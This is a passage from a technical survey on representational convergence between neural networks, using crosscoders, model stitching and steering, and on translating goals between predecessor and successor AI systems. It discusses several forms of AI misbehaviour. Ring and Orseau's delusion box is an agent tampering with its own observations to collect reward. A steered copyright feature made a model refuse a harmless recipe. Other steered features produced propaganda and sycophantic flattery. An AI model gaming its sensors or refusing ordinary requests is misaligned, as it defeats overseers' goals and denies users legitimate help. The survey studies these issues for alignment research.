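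Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which pictures were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks whose representations matched completely would also have the same neighbourhoods.

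In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove a real trend. They showed that the average CKA of two networks with randomly matched inputs is

√(*d*_A *d*_B) / (*n* − 1),

where *d* is a network's *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which its encodings vary. If both effective dimensions are 256 and there are 1,024 inputs, chance alone gives 0.25. For mutual kNN with *k* = 10, chance gives about 0.01 whatever the dimension. When researchers correct the best match over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the layers that match best. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the real match does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

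Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains open.

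Their results don't rescue the Platonic hypothesis, though. Two of the families had only three sizes of model each, so a trend in either could easily be luck. The trends can also depend on how the encodings are processed. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme values from the encodings before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in mutual kNN went from 0.84 to −0.92. The evidence that networks resemble one another more than chance would predict is much stronger than the evidence that they become more alike as they grow.

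### Broad categories and fine detail

A test with 1,024 pictures is also coarse. If it contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent network. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures. In a set that large, a vision model and a language model may produce different matches that are both sensible. The vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with the caption of another car of the same make.

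With *k* = 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed steady when *k* grew in proportion to the number of pictures, so that the neighbours were always the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.

Shi and colleagues point out that adding pictures while keeping *k* fixed tests agreement at a finer scale, because the ten nearest neighbours get closer. They attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to this change of scale. Both groups find that agreement holds at a coarse scale and weakens at a finer one, so they disagree less than it may seem. But Koepke and colleagues are right that networks with the same representation would agree at every scale.

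Results for networks that take the same kind of input may be more relevant to comparing an AI system with its successor. In the tests with 1 million and 15 million items, the overlap between two language models, or between two vision models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast in a separate set of photographs. As they raised the number of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting weights kept nearly the same overlap. A company that replaces one language model with another is therefore in a better position to compare the two than the results for pictures and captions suggest, at least if it trains both in similar ways.

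Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions were the cause, by having an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes. Longer descriptions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. They then measured how similarly two models ranked the distances between photographs. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between pairs of vision models, but 77–85% when the photographs came from a single class. This fits poorly with the conclusion that the models share categories and differ over detail, because ranking distances within a class depends on detail.

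Language models may not become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Most of the models in this dispute date from 2022 and 2023, but Koepke and colleagues tested 55, including recent ones. When capability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the older models' trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted each newer model's similarity to a vision model less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

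### Neighbours without distances

Unlike CKA, mutual kNN compares only nearby inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had therefore mixed up two questions. The paper added a measure that covers all the inputs but still ignores distances. This measure counts the links that two networks' *minimum spanning trees* have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the example with six pictures, A and B share all five links, and A and C share two.

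Across the 204 pairs of models, this overlap rose with ability much as mutual kNN did, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.968. You and colleagues took this as evidence that networks converge globally as well as locally. But Shi and colleagues proved that the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and found that such links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared, so the new measure mostly repeats mutual kNN. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend as models got larger.

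You and colleagues then required distances to agree as well. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|ln(*d*_A/*d*_B)| / τ),

where *d*_A and *d*_B are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for 0.39, and about 35–39% of the original overlap remained. With τ = 0.01, a difference of only 1% has nearly the same effect, and under 6% remained. Any strict test would lower the scores, so the more informative finding is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter.

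More data may not make distances agree. Shi and colleagues trained a simple linear network many times to reproduce its input. Without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their standard for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, however large the finite training set was. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples, so the training method mattered more than the amount of data. The effect of weight decay was less clear in image classifiers, where all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours at the larger training size even without it.

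### World models that predict the results of actions

The networks discussed so far encode pictures or text, but an agent's world model must also predict the effects of the agent's actions. Li, Ma and colleagues compared such world models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026). Each model had a fixed vision encoder and a small *predictor*, which took the encoded scene and an action and predicted the next encoded scene. The predictors had the same design, but the models used four kinds of encoder. Three of these, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, are transformers trained in different ways, and the fourth, ResNet, is an older type of network. The models learned five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope.

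Li and colleagues used mutual kNN to measure how similar the predictors were to a reference, the predictor of one strong DINOv2 model. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the encoders that fed them. As training went on, those with SigLIP and MAE encoders grew more like the reference in most tasks. This suggests that learning to predict the same environment created some of the similarity. The ResNet model stayed different, though it had the same tasks and type of predictor. With longer training, the similarity of the others sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

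Similar neighbours don't guarantee that one model can use another's encodings, so Li and colleagues also tried *stitching*. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. The table shows how often the combined model reached its target:

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
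| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models always solved the maze and succeeded at the wall task 90% and 86% of the time, respectively. The stitched models kept much of this ability in the maze but lost a good deal of it on the wall task. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows mainly to the MAE model's weaker planning. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the MAE model by itself succeeded at the wall task more than half the time. Another model's later layers seem to have made little use of information that the MAE model's own later layers could use. A translation that works in one environment may therefore fail in a harder one.

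None of these world models contains a goal. Someone supplies a picture of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a target *z*_g, and the planner looks for actions that minimise

‖*ẑ*_T − *z*_g‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final encoding *ẑ*_T and the target. Two agents with identical world models will do opposite things if one has a picture of the rope coiled and the other a picture of it straight.

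The formula also shows why agreement about neighbours may not be enough. Suppose two agents have the same target, the picture of the straight rope, but can only leave the rope slightly bent or slightly out of place. Both outcomes may be among the target's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, with perfect overlap for that target. But if one network puts the bent rope farther from the target and the other puts the misplaced rope farther, the agents will choose different outcomes. You et al. found the weakest agreement in these distances, though for pictures and captions rather than world models.

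### A shared world or shared data

Margot Stakenborg argues in *An Ontology of Representations* that where networks do agree, it is because people made their training data, so the agreement may not come from the structure of reality. People choose to photograph cars and to write about them, for example, so a vision model and a language model can arrive at similar concepts of a car by learning what the photographs and the writing have in common. The data also come from instruments built for human senses, and record things at a human scale. In addition, the networks have similar built-in biases, such as a bias toward simple solutions. Stakenborg suggests that a network trained only on quantum simulations, or only on the large-scale structure of the universe, might develop concepts with no counterpart in ordinary photographs.

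Huh and colleagues' view that one world lies behind many kinds of data also assumes a single description to converge on. Stakenborg replies that physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to its own scale. For example, ray optics treats light as straight lines, while wave optics treats it as waves. Where a curved surface focuses light into a bright edge, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and extracting the real pattern from wave optics takes special approximations. The details of a system also don't determine a single broader description. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists divide the possible positions and speeds of its molecules into cells, whose size they have to choose. Even temperature has no single basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light can both have a temperature.

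One reply is that networks trained on more varied data would share more concepts. A network trained on photographs, medical scans and protein structures would have fewer peculiar concepts than one trained on photographs alone. Stakenborg accepts that this may hold across many areas that matter to people. But all of these data would still come from human instruments, and she doubts that concepts from different scales would combine into a single scheme.

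The argument from physics is less of a problem for comparing goals than for the Platonic hypothesis. Physicists all use much the same patchwork of theories. Two AI systems could likewise both use ray optics for spectacles and wave optics for thin films, and share every concept that a goal about spectacles requires. The argument about data is more worrying, because it makes agreement depend on how companies train their systems. The ResNet result fits this argument fairly well, since that model learned the same simulated environments as the others and still did not converge with them. If later systems learn mainly from simulations or their own experiments, the agreement between today's networks may be a poor guide to whether they will agree.

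### From similar encodings to similar goals

Shared concepts make it easier to state two goals in the same terms, but they are no evidence that the goals agree. An arsonist and a firefighter can have the same concept of fire. Similarly, if two systems encode every situation identically but have the utility functions *U* and −*U*, their representational similarity is 1, and the EPIC distance between their goals is also 1, the largest possible value.

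The scores are also averages, and a goal may depend on only a few concepts. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, ten of which show diamonds. If two networks give the same nearest neighbours for the other 990 pictures and entirely different ones for the ten diamonds, the overlap is 0.99. Someone who wanted to hand over the job of guarding a diamond would learn little from that figure. Comparing the two networks' concepts one at a time would be more useful.

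A low score can also be misleading. Suppose a network encodes each car with two numbers, one for its make and one for its pose. If we multiply the second number by 100, nearly every car may get a new nearest neighbour, but the network still records the make. A goal of collecting one make of car would carry over without loss. The scores depend on which differences are large in an encoding, whereas a goal translation can use any difference the encoding records. The small overlap that Koepke and colleagues found in their largest test therefore doesn't show that a vision model and a language model couldn't share a goal.

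Much of what people want AI systems to care about involves concepts such as harm, honesty and consent. The experiments in this dispute used photographs, captions, video, sound and simulated objects, so they are weak evidence about such concepts. A photograph usually shows whether there is a car in the street, but rarely whether somebody has broken a promise. By Huh and colleagues' own reasoning, networks can converge only on information their data share.

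A more direct test would be to give two language models the same short stories and check whether each encodes a white lie as closer to a fraud, because both deceive, or to a gift, because both are kind. Stakenborg's explanation gives some reason to expect the two models to agree, since both learn from the great deal that people write about lying. It also gives reason to expect less agreement between a model that learned about lying from people and a successor that learned about it mostly by interacting with other machines.

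## Finding shared and unshared concepts in two trained models

To compare two models one concept at a time, a researcher has to identify individual concepts in each model, match them between the models, and check that changing a matched concept affects both models in the same way.

At each layer, a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word it reads. Many researchers think a concept usually corresponds to a *direction* in these numbers, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. A list can hold many more directions than it has numbers, as long as the model uses only a few of them at a time.

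### Features and crosscoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It converts the activations **h** into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

**h** ≈ **b** + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ.

Here *f*ⱼ is the strength of *feature* *j*, **d**ⱼ is its direction, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations accurately from few features. Nobody specifies the features in advance. After training, a person or another AI model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example "diamonds".

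Two autoencoders, one for each model, would give a researcher two long lists of features to match. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one list for both models. It reads the two models' activations for the same text and calculates a single strength for each feature, but each model has its own directions:

**h**ᴬ ≈ **b**ᴬ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼᴬ and **h**ᴮ ≈ **b**ᴮ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼᴮ.

If both directions are long, the feature helps rebuild both models' activations, so it counts as shared. If **d**ⱼᴮ has zero length, the feature counts as exclusive to model A.

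Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used this method to compare two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, before and after training for conversation. They scored each feature by

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖**d**_chat‖ − ‖**d**_base‖) / max(‖**d**_chat‖, ‖**d**_base‖)],

and counted features above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A feature with lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.975, so it is chat-only.

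### How false exclusives arise

Many of these seemingly chat-only features were also in the base model. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low by penalizing each feature by its strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

The crosscoder's penalty on length can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Training minimises (*c* − *x*)² + 0.5*x* for each model, where *c* is the true contribution and *x* is the learned length. This gives a length of 0.75 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept then gets the maximum score for a chat-only feature, although the base model also has it.

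The penalty can also let the crosscoder split one concept into two features. A shared feature with strength *f* and two directions of length 1 adds 2*f* to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always occur together add *f* each, so the total is the same and the penalty doesn't favour the correct description, which is the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

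Their test for false exclusives finds the multiple of a chat-only feature that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. If the ratio is near zero, the feature is specific to the chat model. If it is near one, both models have the feature. Many of the 3,176 chat-only features from the early type of crosscoder failed this test. A crosscoder that had no length penalty and kept a fixed number of the strongest features largely avoided both errors. Its chat-only features included some for false information, personal questions and several reasons to refuse a request.

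### Models of different design

A successor may have a different design from its predecessor, with activations of a different length and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to such pairs. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because training rewards a feature more if it helps reconstruct both models' activations. They therefore reserved some of the features, 5% in their main runs, so that each could be used by only one of the models.

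One feature exclusive to Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Its effect was tested by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when the feature was added and gave a more truthful answer when it was subtracted. Over 30 prompts, steering moved Qwen's answers in both directions on a scale of agreement with the party but had almost no effect on Llama's. Steering with a feature exclusive to Llama turned Llama's balanced answers into claims of American superiority but didn't affect Qwen's answers.

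Jiralerspong and Bricken unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they added it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When they subtracted it, the model stopped refusing, but it mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work.

To check that these features were exclusive, they fitted a separate linear map between the two models, used it to carry each direction into the other model, and steered both. A Claude model rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5, and gave all the political features and the copyright feature the lowest similarity. This shows only that a linear map couldn't carry these features across. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the party, just not as a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. An exclusive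 feature in a successor is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may still have a translation.

Most of the exclusive features made no meaningful difference to behaviour. Their number is also a poor measure of how different two models are, because the researchers choose how much of the list to reserve for them. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, reserving space for exclusive features helped find more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. This is acceptable for someone looking for dangerous differences, who can check the results afterwards, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much of a predecessor's ontology a successor has lost.

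### Carrying a concept into another model

The linear maps in these tests come from stitching, the method that joined the layers of two world models in the maze and wall tasks. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between small and large models of the same family. They then measured how much worse the combined model predicted text than the model that supplied its final layers:

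| Models | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% | under +1% | +4.7% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | +11% | +9.1% | under +1% | +1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | +39% | +8.3% | under +1% | +13% |

The small model's activations can be mapped into the large model's space and back almost intact, while the large model's activations lose more when mapped into the small model's space and back. This is encouraging if the small model is the predecessor, because it suggests that the successor has room for everything the predecessor represents. But Chen and colleagues trained each pair of maps to undo each other, so the results show what the larger space can hold, not whether the larger model uses it in the same way.

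A researcher can use a map between two models' activations to transfer individual concepts. A linear probe scores activations **h** as **w**·**h**. To use model A's probe on model B, the researcher translates B's activations into A's activation space with a map *M*_BA and then applies the probe, which gives **w**·(*M*_BA **h**ᴮ). This has the same form as the translated utility function *U*∘φ. To use a steering direction **v** from A on B, the researcher needs a map from A to B, which gives *M*_AB **v**.

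Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted the maps on neutral text, then tested truthfulness and positive sentiment on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for twelve cases in total. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's own score above chance. For example, if the model's own probe scored 0.97 and guessing scored 0.5, a transferred probe that kept 85% of the margin would score 0.90. Transferred steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. With a third concept, questions whose answers the model doesn't know, the probes kept 89–96% and the steering directions 30–79%.

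Probes that start near the maximum have little room to show a loss. On a scale that corrects for this, the carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79%, which was still better than steering in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text.

Even inside one model, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. This matters for comparing goals because a reporter only has to recognise the predecessor's concepts in the successor's activations, but evidence that the successor acts on those concepts as the predecessor did has to come from interventions, which transfer less reliably.

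### Whether value-related concepts transfer as well

The evidence is thin and mixed. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination from Llama and rebuilt them in Qwen from features that the crosscoder had found in both models. The sycophancy direction made the two models flatter users in very similar ways. Within the Llama 3 family, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports mostly similar effects after moving steering directions from smaller models into a larger one. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites earlier work in which directions for power-seeking transferred particularly well between related models.

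However, Sadeghi and Becker set 80% as the threshold for strong sharing before they ran their tests, and only two of the twelve cases reached it for both probing and steering. Those two concerned sentiment, not truthfulness. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Directions that made a model answer in another language also worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Concepts such as honesty and harm are about meaning, so an average success rate is a poor guide to whether any one of them will transfer.

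None of these experiments compared a large set of value-related directions with a matched set of ordinary ones. Such a comparison would need good controls, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has a suitable design. It fits a rotation on some concepts and steers with others that were not used in the fitting. It also tries random directions and a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched concepts, so that a change in the model's behaviour doesn't count as a successful translation if an unrelated push would also cause it.

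### Translation without matching texts

All these methods give both models the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no shared texts. It translates between two models' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. The translator was trained on a million embeddings from one model and a million embeddings of different texts from the other. Training rewarded it for producing translations that a second network could not tell from real embeddings, for recovering the original embedding after translating it there and back, and for keeping texts as close to each other as they were before translation.

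The table shows how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct text's real embedding than to that of any of the other 8,191 texts:

| Translation | Questions and encyclopedia passages | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 51% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |

The translators were trained on texts like those in the middle column. GTE and Stella are so alike that copying an embedding across unchanged also gave 100% on the questions and passages, which makes the last row less impressive. Copying gave 0% in the other four rows.

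This is strong evidence that structure alone can be enough to match two models' concepts. Text embeddings seem to be irregular enough to avoid the problem of the two identical rooms. But a good average can hide a failure, as it did with the hospital records. For GTR to E5, the average similarity between translated and real embeddings was 0.83 on the ordinary texts and 0.82 on the records. On the records, this was no longer close enough to pick out the right one, probably because they resemble one another so much. A goal about one patient would require telling such similar records apart.

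### Teaching a concept to a system that lacks it

When one side lacks a concept that the other has, it may be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had mastered the game by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. So a weaker player trained very differently from a stronger one can still learn some of its concepts. This is easier in chess than in most subjects because both sides share the board and the rules, and researchers can check whether the learner has found the right move.

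Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught language models new words. They added a word to a model's vocabulary and used examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent the word. Including the word in a request could then produce flattery, wrong answers or text of a certain length. They also asked the model what the word meant, and checked its definition by putting it in the request in place of the word and looking for the same effect.

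Some definitions passed this test even though they contained words that people see as unrelated to the concept. Hewitt and colleagues call these words *machine-only synonyms*. They would be a problem for anyone supervising a succession, because a definition could work between two models and still mislead the people who read it.

A predecessor might learn its successor's concepts before judging the successor's goal. Engineers could use a crosscoder to find a feature that only the successor has, collect situations in which that feature is strong, and train a new word for it in the predecessor. After testing the word on new cases, they could use it to describe the successor's plans and ask the predecessor to rank them. Because only the new word changes, the predecessor's other concepts and preferences stay the same, whereas ordinary training could alter the goal that the predecessor is supposed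 to apply.

The drawback is that the rest of the predecessor can respond only to distinctions it can already make. A word for carbon-14 doesn't help a system that processes every isotope the same way. Grandmasters can overcome this limit because practice changes more than their vocabulary.

Even a predecessor that learns the concept has no established value for carbon-14, so its ranking will be a new judgement that may depend on the examples used to teach it. It could rank carbon-14 diamond as worthless if the examples are mostly about radioactive waste, or as equal to any other diamond if they are mostly about drill bits. Engineers could teach the concept to several copies of the predecessor from different examples and check whether their rankings agree. If they do, the shared ranking is a better guide to the old goal than a map fitted only to predictions.

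### Unstable dictionaries and readable neurons

A concept that is missing from a list of features isn't necessarily missing from the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting values. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only 30% were common to different runs. Crosscoders vary too. In three runs with different starting values, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the broad Communist Party feature every time, but the American exceptionalism feature only twice.

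This may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur carry most of the information a model uses to predict text. The other features have little effect individually, but they reflect groups of directions that do recur, and each run divides these groups up differently. For example, two runs might describe the same plane with different axes. A goal that depends on position in that plane would carry over even if no axis from one run matched an axis from the other, much as Ben's two features were enough to express Alice's verdict on every story.

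Several groups have gone back to studying a network's own *neurons*, its individual computing units, which don't depend on a separately trained list. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from autoencoders. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

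Part of the change comes from looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the same contribution for two unrelated topics. It adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

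Even if its neurons are readable, a larger successor gives researchers many more of them to compare. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the increase in error within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22% as the models grew, but the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

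Neurons are most useful when the successor is a modified copy of the predecessor, because each neuron then has an obvious counterpart. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models neuron by neuron before and after extra training. It found that the training reused functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour. Two models trained separately have no such pairing, so someone has to match their neurons by description or effect.

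Matching neurons one-to-one between two models may fail even if we can interpret every neuron. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. Extra capacity can therefore split a predecessor's category without any new discovery about the world. A search for a single "car" neuron in the successor might find nothing, even though the successor distinguishes more kinds of car.

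Researchers are unlikely to have a complete inventory of two models' concepts soon. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into all their components, towards work that would help with safety sooner. Researchers will probably keep choosing which concepts to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for instance, picked features for close study by searching the labels for potentially concerning ones. That search would find a feature for propaganda but would probably miss a difference in whether the models count carbon-14 as carbon.

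### Matching concepts with different effects

Two models can have the same feature and use it differently. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off a later component for moving information between words. When they transferred the feature to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one such component, but it also switched another on, which they couldn't explain.

Differences in how much weight two models give a shared feature are harder to see. Suppose two AI sales assistants both have a feature for "this customer is about to buy something unsuitable". One always warns the customer, while the other does so only if the sale is worth less than £20. A crosscoder could show the feature as shared, and a probe for it could transfer perfectly. Steering might not separate the assistants either, because a strong enough push could make both give a warning. An engineer would have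 to raise the price of the unsuitable product without steering the feature, and see at what price, if any, each assistant stopped warning the customer.

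## Goals defined so that no translation is needed

Matching concepts between two networks is slow and often incomplete, so some researchers have looked for goals that don't require it. The terms of such a goal would keep their meaning no matter what the agent came to believe about the world.

### Goals about what the agent senses

A robot's camera still delivers pixels whatever the robot comes to believe about physics. For this reason, De Blanc notes, a goal defined entirely over *percepts*, the signals an agent receives, avoids ontological crises. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as considering every computable hypothesis about its environment, giving simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, and choosing the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because this calculation is uncomputable.

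At each step *t*, AIXI receives an observation and a number *r*ₜ, its reward. Its utility is Σₜ γₜ*r*ₜ, where the weights γₜ have a finite sum. AIXI's hypotheses may be about atoms or quantum fields, but its utility function refers to neither. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces this utility with any continuous function of the whole history of actions and percepts. Roughly, "continuous" means that one can approximate a history's value as closely as one likes from a long enough initial part of it.

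Two systems with the same sensors and actions have the same possible histories, so we can compare their goals without a map like φ. But even with only two actions and four possible percepts, there are over a billion histories of ten steps. And if the successor has a new camera, its possible histories differ from the predecessor's, so someone has to translate between the two cameras' signals.

A match between two such goals may also mean very little. Suppose one warehouse manager rewards a robot whenever the aisles are clear, and another rewards a second robot whenever the aisles are blocked. The robots' goals are identical as functions of the reward signal, but one robot will clear the aisles and the other will block them.

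Goals defined this way lose their connection to the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses the *delusion box*, Ring and Orseau's hypothetical device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that maximises reward gets 1 at every step if it uses the box, and less than 1 on average if it doesn't. Suppose working without the box earns 0.8 per step and trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns nothing. The agent should use the box once it is more than 80% sure that the box exists, and it can explore until it is. Designers can choose a goal other than reward from Wyeth and Hutter's wider class, but any goal in that class gives the same value to a real picture of the diamond and a perfect fake if the rest of the history is the same.

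Because histories include actions, these goals can express slightly more than what the sensors show. A predecessor that knows it starts in room A of the two-room building can aim for "an even number of switches so far". This goal transfers to any successor that starts in the same room, but it fails if somebody moves the robot to the other room.

Even percepts leave some cases open, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict that the percepts will stop. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2. Each time it takes the risk, there is a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the end only means that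 the hypothesis makes no more predictions, and the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, 1, from then on, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. Two successors with the same reward rule could therefore make opposite choices if they interpret the end differently.

One response to the delusion box is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of its environment, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling its sensors. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a learned model is only an approximation, so the agent should recompute its utility function as the model improves. The proposal makes this recomputation part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose whether to do it. Someone still has to translate the goal by supplying a procedure that finds the same things in each new model.

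### An ontology fixed in advance

Designers could instead prevent the agent from changing its ontology. Arbital's article on ontology identification describes a hypothetical version of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. It has the same goal as the diamond maximiser, and a fixed rule links each simulated universe to the agent's sensors, for example by reading the simulated light that falls on its webcam. Two such agents share one list of states, so we can compare their utility functions directly.

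AIXI-atomic runs into trouble when it sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest remaining explanation is that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. It has a reason to turn real coal into real diamond only if doing so somehow affects that outer universe.

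Arbital compares AIXI-atomic with an agent that accepts quantum physics but gives every quantum universe the same utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is

Σ_w *P*(*w*) *U*(*w*, *a*),

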